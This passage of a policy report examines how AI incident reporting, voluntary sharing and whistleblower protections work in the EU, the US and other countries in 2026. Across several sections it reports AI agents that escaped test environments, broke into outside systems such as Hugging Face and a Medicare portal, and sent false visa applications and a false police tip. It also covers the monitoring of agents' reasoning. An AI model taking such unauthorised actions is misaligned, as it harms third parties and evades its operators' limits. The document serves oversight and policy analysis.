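The EU has dealt with the two companies in several steps that differ in legal weight, but press reports often call all of them investigations.

| Date (2026) | Step | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic each tell the Commission about their incidents before going public | Company notice; the AI Office could not yet compel answers |
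| August 2 | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers | |
| August 29 | The Office sends its first requests for information, to developers it does not name | Binding, but preliminary |
| October | The Commission asks OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents | Binding, if sent under the Act's formal powers |
| November 24 | The Commission has both companies' replies | |
| December 4 | Bloomberg reports plans for formal proceedings | None until the Commission opens them |

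Commission officials described the July notices to reporters on July 31, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, a day after discovering it, so its first notice was well within the Code's five-day deadline. Anthropic identified its three incidents by July 24 and published on July 30. It therefore told the Commission within six days, and may or may not have met the deadline.

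The AI Office judged the documents that the companies had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report of October 14. The notices are not public, so outsiders can't tell what was missing, but the follow-up questions give some idea. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, which of them affected European companies and how the two developers have changed their risk assessments since, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

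It isn't entirely clear which requests were about the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said in October that the Office had asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives almost exactly the same subjects for the August 29 requests. KultureGeek reports that each company received two requests, so there may have been a general one in August and one about the hacks in October.

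Providers of general-purpose models that ignore a request for information or give misleading answers risk a fine of up to the 3% maximum, according to Mondaq. A request comes before formal proceedings and implies no finding against the company. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the EU as investigating the two companies, and Fischer and Presta write that the Office opened an investigation. But a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

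As of December 5, 2026, the Commission has announced no formal proceedings. Bloomberg's sources expect them as early as this month, though the decision could slip to January. If the replies don't satisfy the Office, it can evaluate the models itself, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. A formal case would be politically difficult, since President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

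Victims of an incident have little role in this process. The AI Office's public complaints tool doesn't cover the duties in Article 55, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build products on a provider's model have their own complaints channel, and insiders have an anonymous one, but neither is open to a business whose only connection to the model is that it was hacked. GovAI notes that the Act also doesn't require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

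### Duties in other countries

In July 2025, Wei and Heim found only two jurisdictions, the EU and China, that required incident reporting for general-purpose AI. California has since joined them, and New York and Illinois will in January. Other jurisdictions have done much less.

Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions as of July 30, 2026, excluding the United States and China. Eight had no duty to report serious incidents: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany had no such duty of their own but are subject to the EU's. Across all twenty, the researchers found 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of reporting, and 19 of those state no consequence for not reporting.

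Outside the EU, no country in the sample places a binding duty on the company that built the model. The duties that exist fall on somebody else:

| Jurisdiction | Who reports | Period | Consequence of not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Fines |
| Brazil, rules for the courts | Judicial bodies using generative AI | 72 hours | Corrective action |
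| India, rules for online intermediaries | Platforms, about certain criminal material | None | Loss of legal protection |
| South Korea, financial guidelines | Financial companies | "Immediately" | None |

South Korea has a binding AI law with a computing threshold for large models, but the law creates no channel for reporting incidents. The only reporting provision is in voluntary guidance from the financial supervisor to the firms it oversees. On near misses, this guidance is stricter than the EU's Code, because a financial company should report when an incident that risks becoming systemic "may occur", without first judging whether the matter is material.

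Several countries handle AI incidents through reporting systems that they built for cyberattacks, money laundering or data breaches. This saves time and money because the regulator already knows the companies and has power over them. But the old reporting triggers still apply, so a company may not have to tell anyone about an AI failure that leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and moves no suspicious money.

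Schwab and colleagues count 45 Australian provisions on general-purpose AI across the four areas they studied. Only two concern incident reporting, and neither binds a developer. When OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, no AI reporting rule in the mapping set a deadline for telling the government, though OpenAI may have had duties under other Australian laws.

### Nobody has to put the reports together

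Every duty in the mapping requires one actor to report on what it controls. A developer reports on its own model, a platform on its own service and a public body on itself. No provision requires anyone to combine reports from different developers and look for a shared cause.

The break-ins during Irregular's tests show why this matters. Even if Anthropic, Google and Meta had all filed perfect reports, each would have described only one company's accident. The EU's AI Office would be well placed to notice the common partner because it would receive all the reports. But the law does not require anyone to look for such a link, and Irregular, which knew about several of the cases, is not the provider of any of the models.

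Financial rules on operational resilience require firms to examine their incidents together to find common root causes. Schwab and colleagues found no equivalent in any AI instrument they studied. Even such a duty would only connect incidents within one firm. An authority would have to compare reports from different developers to find faults they share.

### China and the 24-country comparison

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares 24 countries, including China and the United States, on evidence up to August 31, 2026. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Its report finds relatively stable arrangements for "risk incident reporting and near-miss sharing" in only six of the countries. Sixteen have comparable arrangements for monitoring AI risks, so governments seem to have found it easier to monitor risks than to get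 others to report incidents.

The label may overstate what the six countries have done about near misses. To qualify, a country needs an official channel for AI incidents, a legal duty to report them and a published record of handling at least one since 2024. It can meet all three conditions without covering near misses. Even the highest grade does not require covering them, because a country can instead show that it responded officially to an incident in a public database.

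The figure of six is also hard to compare with the mapping of twenty jurisdictions. The World Internet Conference counts EU law separately for France, Germany and Italy, so those three could make up half the total. It also counts state and provincial rules, and duties on parties other than the developer.

The report describes a growing set of targeted Chinese rules for generative AI services, labels on generated content, human-like chat services and agents. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to tell the authorities when they discover illegal content. Because this duty depends on what a model produces, it might not cover an agent that secretly broke into another company's server, although China's general cybersecurity rules could still require a report.

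Only seven of the 24 countries have relatively stable arrangements for notifying one another of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. For now, if an AI agent enters a government's systems from abroad, that government will usually depend on the developer to tell it.

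## Voluntary reporting and information sharing

In the United States, a developer whose AI agent escapes often has no clear legal duty to tell anyone. State laws mostly require reports after someone has died or been injured, and Fischer and Presta note that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such escapes. Overseers learn about other incidents only if companies choose to share them, either under an agreement or because officials have asked. By December 2026 there were four main arrangements for this voluntary sharing.

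| Arrangement | Who tells whom | Protection for the sender | If a company stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement (March 2025) | Six developers tell one another | Recipients may use the information only for safety and security | No known penalty |
| Guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA (October 2026) | Developers tell affected parties, two federal centres and sometimes the public | None specified | No penalty, though a court may later hold it against the company |
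| The White House task force's demand (October 2026) | Developers tell affected parties and federal officials | Under discussion | Unspecified consequences |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Countries and companies share alerts about serious incidents | None known | No deadline to miss |

### What developers tell one another

In March 2025 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information about frontier AI. Only these companies sent or received information under the agreement in its first year. The Forum wants to bring in other developers and explore sharing with governments, but a regulator could not count on learning anything this way.

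Whatever a member shares has to fit one of three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality. Examples are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in its training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission. Members can share who the attackers are, how they work and what technical traces they leave.
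- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as offensive hacking, help with biological or nuclear weapons, and model autonomy.

Competitors who exchange information may break antitrust law if a conversation about safety turns into one about products or release dates. They may also give away trade secrets, because a detailed description of a model's weakness can reveal how its developer built it. The Forum set up legal and technical arrangements to deal with both risks. It also limits members to nine uses of what they receive, including threat detection, model evaluations, safety research and planning for incidents. For example, a member may use the information to generate synthetic training data, but only to close known safety gaps. This limit looks hard to enforce, since an engineer who learns something about a rival's model will still know it when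 they return to product work.

The Forum calls the first year's results promising. It says the agreement has led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies and produced practical resources for countering misuse, but its May 2026 brief contains no figures or examples that an outsider could check.

The categories suit attacks on models much better than attacks by models. The autonomous hacking by OpenAI's agents probably fits under capabilities of concern. The open internet connection in Irregular's test machines fits badly, because it was a fault in a test environment rather than in a model. OpenAI's decision on June 27 to let the evaluation continue fits none of the categories. A member that described its agents' behaviour in full but left out that its staff had seen a warning and set it aside would still have kept to the agreement.

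There is also little sign that OpenAI used the agreement to warn other members in 2026, when it could have. A team at OpenAI saw agents on the internet in late May, and models at three other members, Anthropic, Google and Meta, broke out of tests that shared one fault. Yet Anthropic began searching its records only after OpenAI's public announcement in July. OpenAI may have told members something earlier, since outsiders can't see their private communications, but then at least one of the others would probably have started looking in June.

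### What the federal agencies ask companies to record

On October 16, 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. This guidance covers much of what the state laws leave out. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), CISA particularly had in mind unreleased agents running with reduced safeguards. Most of the known incidents of 2026 involved such agents.

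The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits, including limits the operator never spelled out. This matters for cases like Anthropic's, in which the company had set no explicit limits on where its models could look for the hidden flag. A model that looked for it on a real company's server broke an implicit limit, which is enough to meet the definition.

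A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or the information on it is the target of a cybersecurity incident. The Hugging Face breach was both, because OpenAI lost control of its agents and Hugging Face suffered an intrusion. But a control incident need not involve hacking. National Law Review lists the agencies' other examples, which include operating machinery in unauthorised ways, making unauthorised financial transactions and contacting outsiders without permission. The false tip to Philadelphia's police fits the last of these.

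The agencies want companies to keep enough evidence to work out afterwards what an agent did and why:

- time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs of the agent's steps, its use of tools and its written reasoning
- the model's weights, including intermediate versions saved during training
- the test environment, with its network logs
- actions that the agent attempted and the system refused

People should verify the key facts, and a model from a different family should cross-check them, presumably because a model from the same family as the misbehaving one might share its faults. Investigators should also look at similar agents. If OpenAI had done this thoroughly in early July, it might have connected the server takeover with the messages its research team had seen in May.

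The list includes some decisions as well as events. Senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk before a run starts or resumes, and the company should document its decision to restart and the risk it accepted. It should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, such as by replaying the incident. A company that followed these practices would have a written record of who approved the July 7 restart and why.

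### Who should hear about a control incident

Under the guidance, developers should report to four groups. They should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if the agent only passed through on its way to another target, and give the affected parties' responders a timeline and transcripts. They should also make any report that the law requires, such as a cybersecurity report to CISA. They can then voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to two federal centres, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. Finally, they should share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

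A voluntary report should focus on the agent's unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them, not only on which systems it got into. That would give the government more than California's four short entries. The port sweep of June 27 would almost certainly qualify, since agents were using a company server for unauthorised purposes. The same event falls well outside California's definition unless someone can show both deception and increased catastrophic risk. The broadest definition in American policy is therefore in a document that no company has to follow.

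The voluntary practices may still acquire some force. An article in National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably, and that the agencies' definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. It also notes that the agencies did not address legal privilege, and suggests that companies have a lawyer direct investigations and after-action reports where appropriate. This is normal legal advice, but it would make the most candid document about an incident harder for a court or regulator to obtain.

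Victims get less from the guidance than developers do. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent behaviour that four developers disclosed between July and October. In about half of them, the behaviour reached an outside party, and none of those parties belongs to the guidance's stated audience. He also complains that the recommended monitoring leaves out identity records, such as the access tokens an agent uses to enter someone else's service. Mitiga sells security services, but the point is sound, because the victim holds those records and the agent does not write them. Outsiders had no records to check in the other half of the cases, where the behaviour did not reach an outside party.

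NIST also plans to examine what AI incident reports need to contain and to set up a community where organisations can exchange lessons, according to MeriTalk.

### The accord and the demand for immediate disclosure

On September 29, 2026, while the agencies were finishing their guidance, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They committed to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* adds that the companies would work to keep their tools from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways".

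President Trump called the standards "morally binding". The accord seems to have no legal force, as El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* points out, and its reported commitments do not include telling the government when the controls fail.

On October 4 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of advisers under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Five days later the false visa applications that Anthropic's model had sent became public, and the group responded that notifying people and repairing the harm was a national security duty and not optional. Clayton also demanded that Anthropic be immediately and fully transparent with everyone affected and with the public, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

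The group warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *US requires AI companies to report incidents* (UA.News) notes that the statement came with no mechanism for monitoring compliance and no stated sanction. Clayton said of companies whose products hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." Existing law only partly supports that position. Fischer and Presta explain that the main federal hacking statute requires proof of intentional access, which is difficult when an AI system acted by itself.

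### Whether the federal reporting process exists

At the task force's first formal meeting, on October 15, Emil Michael, a defence official, was assigned to design the federal reporting process. Two days later Clayton said that the group was considering making reports mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Mandatory reporting would be hard to reconcile with the president's position, since he has ruled out federal regulation of AI.

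Michael was still describing progress on the reporting standards on November 12, CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports. On December 3 officials met the accord's signatories and announced some dates, which appear in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
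| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from entering systems unexpectedly |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

As of December 5, the government has not announced a process for reporting control incidents. Developers can report them to the two centres named in the October guidance, but there is no federal form, deadline or promise of protection designed for such reports. The task force's recommendations to the president are due in the first half of February 2027, whether the 120-day limit runs from its creation or its first meeting.

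CISA, which receives companies' cybersecurity reports, is not on the White House's AI task force. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports experts' warnings that without CISA the group could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure. It would also be odd to design a reporting system without the agency that has the most relevant experience.

Accounts of the November 12 meeting differ over whom the officials want to protect. In the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relays Bloomberg's report that the task force urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences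 have been overwhelmed by an AI-driven attack. CNA's report, from Reuters, also concerns potential victims, namely critical infrastructure operators that want to disclose attacks and weaknesses without legal consequences.

Relief for victims would help outsiders' evidence reach the government, but it would not make it easier for a developer to admit that its own agent was the attacker. Victims may also lose some protection they already have. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies monitor their networks and share information about digital threats without breaking wiretapping rules. As of November, it was due to expire in December.

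### Alerts between countries

Agents cross borders easily, and Australia learned of the Medicare breach from an American company's email. On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an attempt to make such warnings routine. The signatories, including France, Canada, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

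The Paris Call sets no deadlines. OpenAI told Australia about the breach at least 29 days after discovering it, and a signatory that took just as long to send an international alert would still keep its promise under the Call. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Only Anthropic and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum and signed both the White House accord and the Paris Call. The Forum and the accord would therefore cover an incident at Google, but there would be no promise of an international alert.

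On November 30 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", in a statement from the UK Prime Minister's Office titled *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026). It would cover the disclosure of risks and incidents, human oversight, and independent checks. Britain will pursue it during its G20 presidency in 2027. The main attraction of negotiating in the G20 is that it includes both the United States and China, though this is also the main difficulty.

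Nobody has yet settled who would disclose what to whom under the Compact. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). If negotiations are slow, British authorities could wait a long time for a domestic duty to report.

### Whether voluntary channels bring earlier warnings

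The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary channels are better at revealing near misses and other early signs, because companies share less when they expect a penalty. OpenAI's 2026 announcement about Hugging Face, which California did not require, supports this. It led Anthropic to find its own three break-ins and, through Irregular, led the other developers to find theirs. No mandatory report is known to have been as useful.

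However, OpenAI had less choice than this suggests, because Hugging Face had already published news of the break-in and had found the name of an OpenAI server. When no outsider was investigating, developers' responses ranged from Anthropic's publication within a week to Google's silence of seven or eight weeks. Fischer and Presta note that Google ended its silence only when The Wall Street Journal asked for a comment.

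Companies also choose which incidents to report. OpenAI published six reports in September, none of which covered the Medicare breach. The reports came with a reporting framework that the company had devised itself, according to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026).

Fear of penalties does not explain these delays very well, because no American incident-reporting law clearly applied to any of the cases, and OpenAI and Google gave other reasons. Companies also worry about lawsuits and their reputations, and a promise that regulators won't punish them doesn't remove those concerns. The Forum is probably right that harsh penalties discourage candour, but companies won't necessarily report promptly without such penalties.

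Developers have more reason to share some kinds of information than others. A company that reports a jailbreak that works on several companies' models isn't singled out for embarrassment and may get help with a fix. But if its staff saw a warning and let a test continue, giving an honest account helps every other developer while harming the company itself. OpenAI published the advice of June 27 two months late, after the break-in had made an explanation unavoidable. Other companies may have made similar decisions after which nothing went visibly wrong, and none of the four arrangements gives them much reason to disclose those decisions.

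The American government's own channel isn't clearly free of punishment either, so a company's lawyer would have reason to keep a voluntary report short. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, helps lead the task force, and Shorouk News reports that within days of the accord his agency laid the groundwork for legal action against AI companies over product safety. Scott Kupor, another task force leader, has talked about independent auditors and possible enforcement. He said the government would not simply rely on companies to vouch for themselves, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

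Kupor's impatience is understandable, because the public learned of the allegation of more than 80 escapes at OpenAI through California's investigation and lawsuit, not through any voluntary channel.

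## Whistleblowers

Before OpenAI published its technical report in August, only an insider could have told an overseer that on-call staff had advised letting the hacking test continue on June 27. No incident law clearly required OpenAI to report the advice, and victims' logs could not have contained it.

A whistleblower is a person, usually an employee, who reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation to someone who may be able to act on it. Whistleblowers can reveal decisions and ignored warnings, and correct a company's public statements. For example, an employee who had worked on the July 19 alert could have told a regulator that OpenAI's first public statement gave a misleading impression of how the company discovered the attack on Hugging Face.

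*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, counted whistleblower protections among the key tools for transparency because they can reveal more than developers choose to disclose. But insiders can't help with events that nobody at the company has noticed, such as the break-in at Hugging Face while it was going on.

### From exit agreements to legislation

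In 2024 an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, risked nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law had offered him little help. In June 2024 he and 12 other current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories objected that sweeping confidentiality terms kept them from voicing concerns. They said ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

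OpenAI had also fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov that spring for allegedly leaking information, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

California's SB 53 has since partly addressed both complaints in the letter. It bars frontier developers from using contracts or policies to prevent certain disclosures, and it protects some employees who report a danger even if the company has broken no law. But the ban covers only disclosures the act protects, which go to officials or to people inside the company, so SB 53 by itself would not stop a developer from asking departing staff to promise not to criticise it in public.

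### California's protections

SB 53's whistleblower rules are in California's Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces. They work alongside an older state law that protects any employee who reports a violation of the law to a government agency or a manager.

Because SB 53 is a law, any employee of a frontier developer can now report that the company has broken it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives examples of violations an employee could report to the authorities: failing to report a critical safety incident, departing from the company's published safety framework, or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

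Far fewer people can report a danger that breaks no law. The act reserves this right for "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. The danger must also result from a catastrophic risk, which has the same threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

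It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI thinks the term could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. The Labor Code's own definition of a critical safety incident gives some support to the broad reading. Under that definition, the theft of a model's weights counts if it leads to a loss of property, whereas a developer has to report a theft only if somebody dies or is injured.

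A covered employee may make a protected disclosure to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or a covered colleague who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list excludes journalists, the public and outside evaluators such as METR. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress, and notes that the act does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent.

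Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director whom the employee has accused.

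The anonymity may be weak. If only a dozen people had access to the facts in a report, the company could probably guess who wrote it, and LawAI points out that nothing in the act explicitly stops it from trying. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but is protected from retaliation under this section only if they had reasonable cause for their belief. Someone sincere with thin evidence could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under the section if the company identified and fired them.

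The rules on proof are much more favorable to employees. An employee who sues has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then meet the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence to prove that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. A court can also intervene while the case is pending. It must first consider the chilling effect on other employees, and an appeal does not suspend its order.

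California's Labor Commissioner can fine a company at most $10,000 for a violation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold. A lawsuit for damages and legal fees is a more serious deterrent, but the employee has to bring it.

### A May warning in the internal channel

OpenAI's own timeline can be used to test how this would work. Suppose a covered employee was on the team that saw agents on the internet in late May, thought the company was ignoring the problem, and immediately used the anonymous channel.

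The employee would have been due an update by late June, around the time of the port sweep alert. The directors might not have seen the report before the agents entered Hugging Face on July 11, because the law lets the company wait up to three months before showing it to them. The company could easily have met every legal deadline without the report stopping anything. The main benefit would have been a written record of the warning, which the leaders handling the July 5 incident might have found useful.

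The employee could also have gone to the attorney general without waiting. To verify the report, the attorney general's office would have needed staff who understood what agents can do with an internet connection, as well as the logs, which OpenAI held. An employee who copied the logs as proof would have risked a dispute over confidential data.

Even a verified report might not have led to any action. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The attorney general can do far more with a report that a company has broken its own safety framework, because that violates SB 53. The effect of an employee's warning therefore depends partly on what the company has publicly promised.

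### People and dangers the law leaves out

An early version of SB 53 protected contractors, but legislators removed that protection, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. This is a large gap, because developers hire contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. If an engineer at Irregular had noticed that its test machines were connected to the internet and warned the attorney general, SB 53 would not have protected the engineer, because the engineer did not work for a frontier developer.

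The act doesn't mention former employees either. It also doesn't protect employees' families, which may matter in the San Francisco area, where LawAI says both spouses often work in AI.

Some staff may not know whether they have these rights. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large one, although Anthropic is very likely a frontier developer too. An employee who has to work out the company's training compute before reporting a danger may well keep quiet.

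Whistleblowers who report lawful but dangerous conduct are hard to protect because there is no simple test for danger. A court can decide whether a company broke the law by comparing its conduct with the statute, but to decide whether a danger was real, it has to assess how likely and how serious the harm was, often before any harm has happened. California deals with this by setting a very high threshold for harm, which can produce strange results. On a literal reading, a 1% chance of a thousand deaths might count as a catastrophic risk, while the near-certainty of 40 deaths would not.

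Some whistleblower laws set a lower threshold. New York's general whistleblower law covers a significant danger to even one person and protects contractors. US federal employees have long been able to report a "substantial and specific" danger, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up.

### Europe's rules and the pending federal bill

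Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and extends to relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. If a person reports a breach and is then dismissed or otherwise disadvantaged, the employer has to prove that it had other grounds. The directive also protects people who go public, but only in limited circumstances, such as when there is an imminent danger to the public.

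The directive covers breaches of law, including conduct that defeats a law's purpose, but does not generally cover dangers that are lawful. However, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious warning could itself be a breach. The dispute over whether the Act covers testing would also matter here.

Since November 2025 the AI Office has run an encrypted online tool for such reports, which lets its staff question the person reporting without learning who they are. A researcher in San Francisco can use it, but if their employer found out, they would probably have to rely on Californian law for protection, and SB 53 does not include foreign regulators among the recipients of protected reports.

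The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025. The table compares the bill with the laws already in force.

| | California (SB 53 and the older state law) | EU directive | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees; only covered employees for dangers that break no law | Employees, contractors, former staff, applicants | Current and former employees, contractors |
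| What they can report | Violations of law; dangers from catastrophic risks | Breaches of the AI Act | Substantial and specific dangers; violations of federal AI-related law; security weaknesses |
| Status on December 5, 2026 | In force | In force | Pending |

The bill would also treat a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger as a violation, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). This provision is the best fit for decisions like the one OpenAI's staff made on June 27. Employees could take a concern to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. If the company retaliated, they could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

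Legal 500 reads the original bill as covering contractors, while Sayidali and colleagues say a later version added them. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered that version in June 2026 as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress normally passes every year.

The original bill went to a Senate committee that Chuck Grassley does not chair. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block, but it was still pending in November. The defence bill's passage was also in doubt, mainly because of disputes over military spending and Iran, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). If neither bill passes before the new Congress begins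 in January, supporters will have to reintroduce the protections in a new one.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had argued for keeping models' written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

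The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal feature, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid model designs whose reasoning people can't read. Balesni wrote a similar proposal inside OpenAI. He says he shared a version with Greenblatt after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it and after he had removed company secrets. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs from the Hugging Face case. Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

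On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

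The researchers say that they never received a written explanation. They describe the reasons they were given as follows.

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their response |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He denies leaking the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier; she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

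Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Korbak thinks it fired him for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its October 9 statement, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces, the company referred to "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' letter described and insisted that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers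 over Signal chats* notes that OpenAI has alleged a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details.

Outsiders can't settle this from public information. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing the secrets it wants to protect, or it may have very little. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. The researchers spoke publicly about their concerns for months while working at OpenAI, which counts somewhat in the company's favour. But its refusal to give specific reasons, even to the people it fired, makes its account hard to believe.

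A court could find out more. If one of the researchers had warned a manager about a danger that SB 53 covers, and could show that the warning contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove its independent reasons by clear and convincing evidence, and merely citing a "breach of trust" would not be enough. But it is far from certain that the law applies. A general worry about unreadable reasoning may not count as a "specific" danger, and SB 53 does not protect disclosures to METR, because METR is not a government body.

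The dismissals could discourage other staff, whichever account is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise concerns. This evidence comes from one side of the dispute, but the fear would be reasonable, since staff don't know what the three did wrong.

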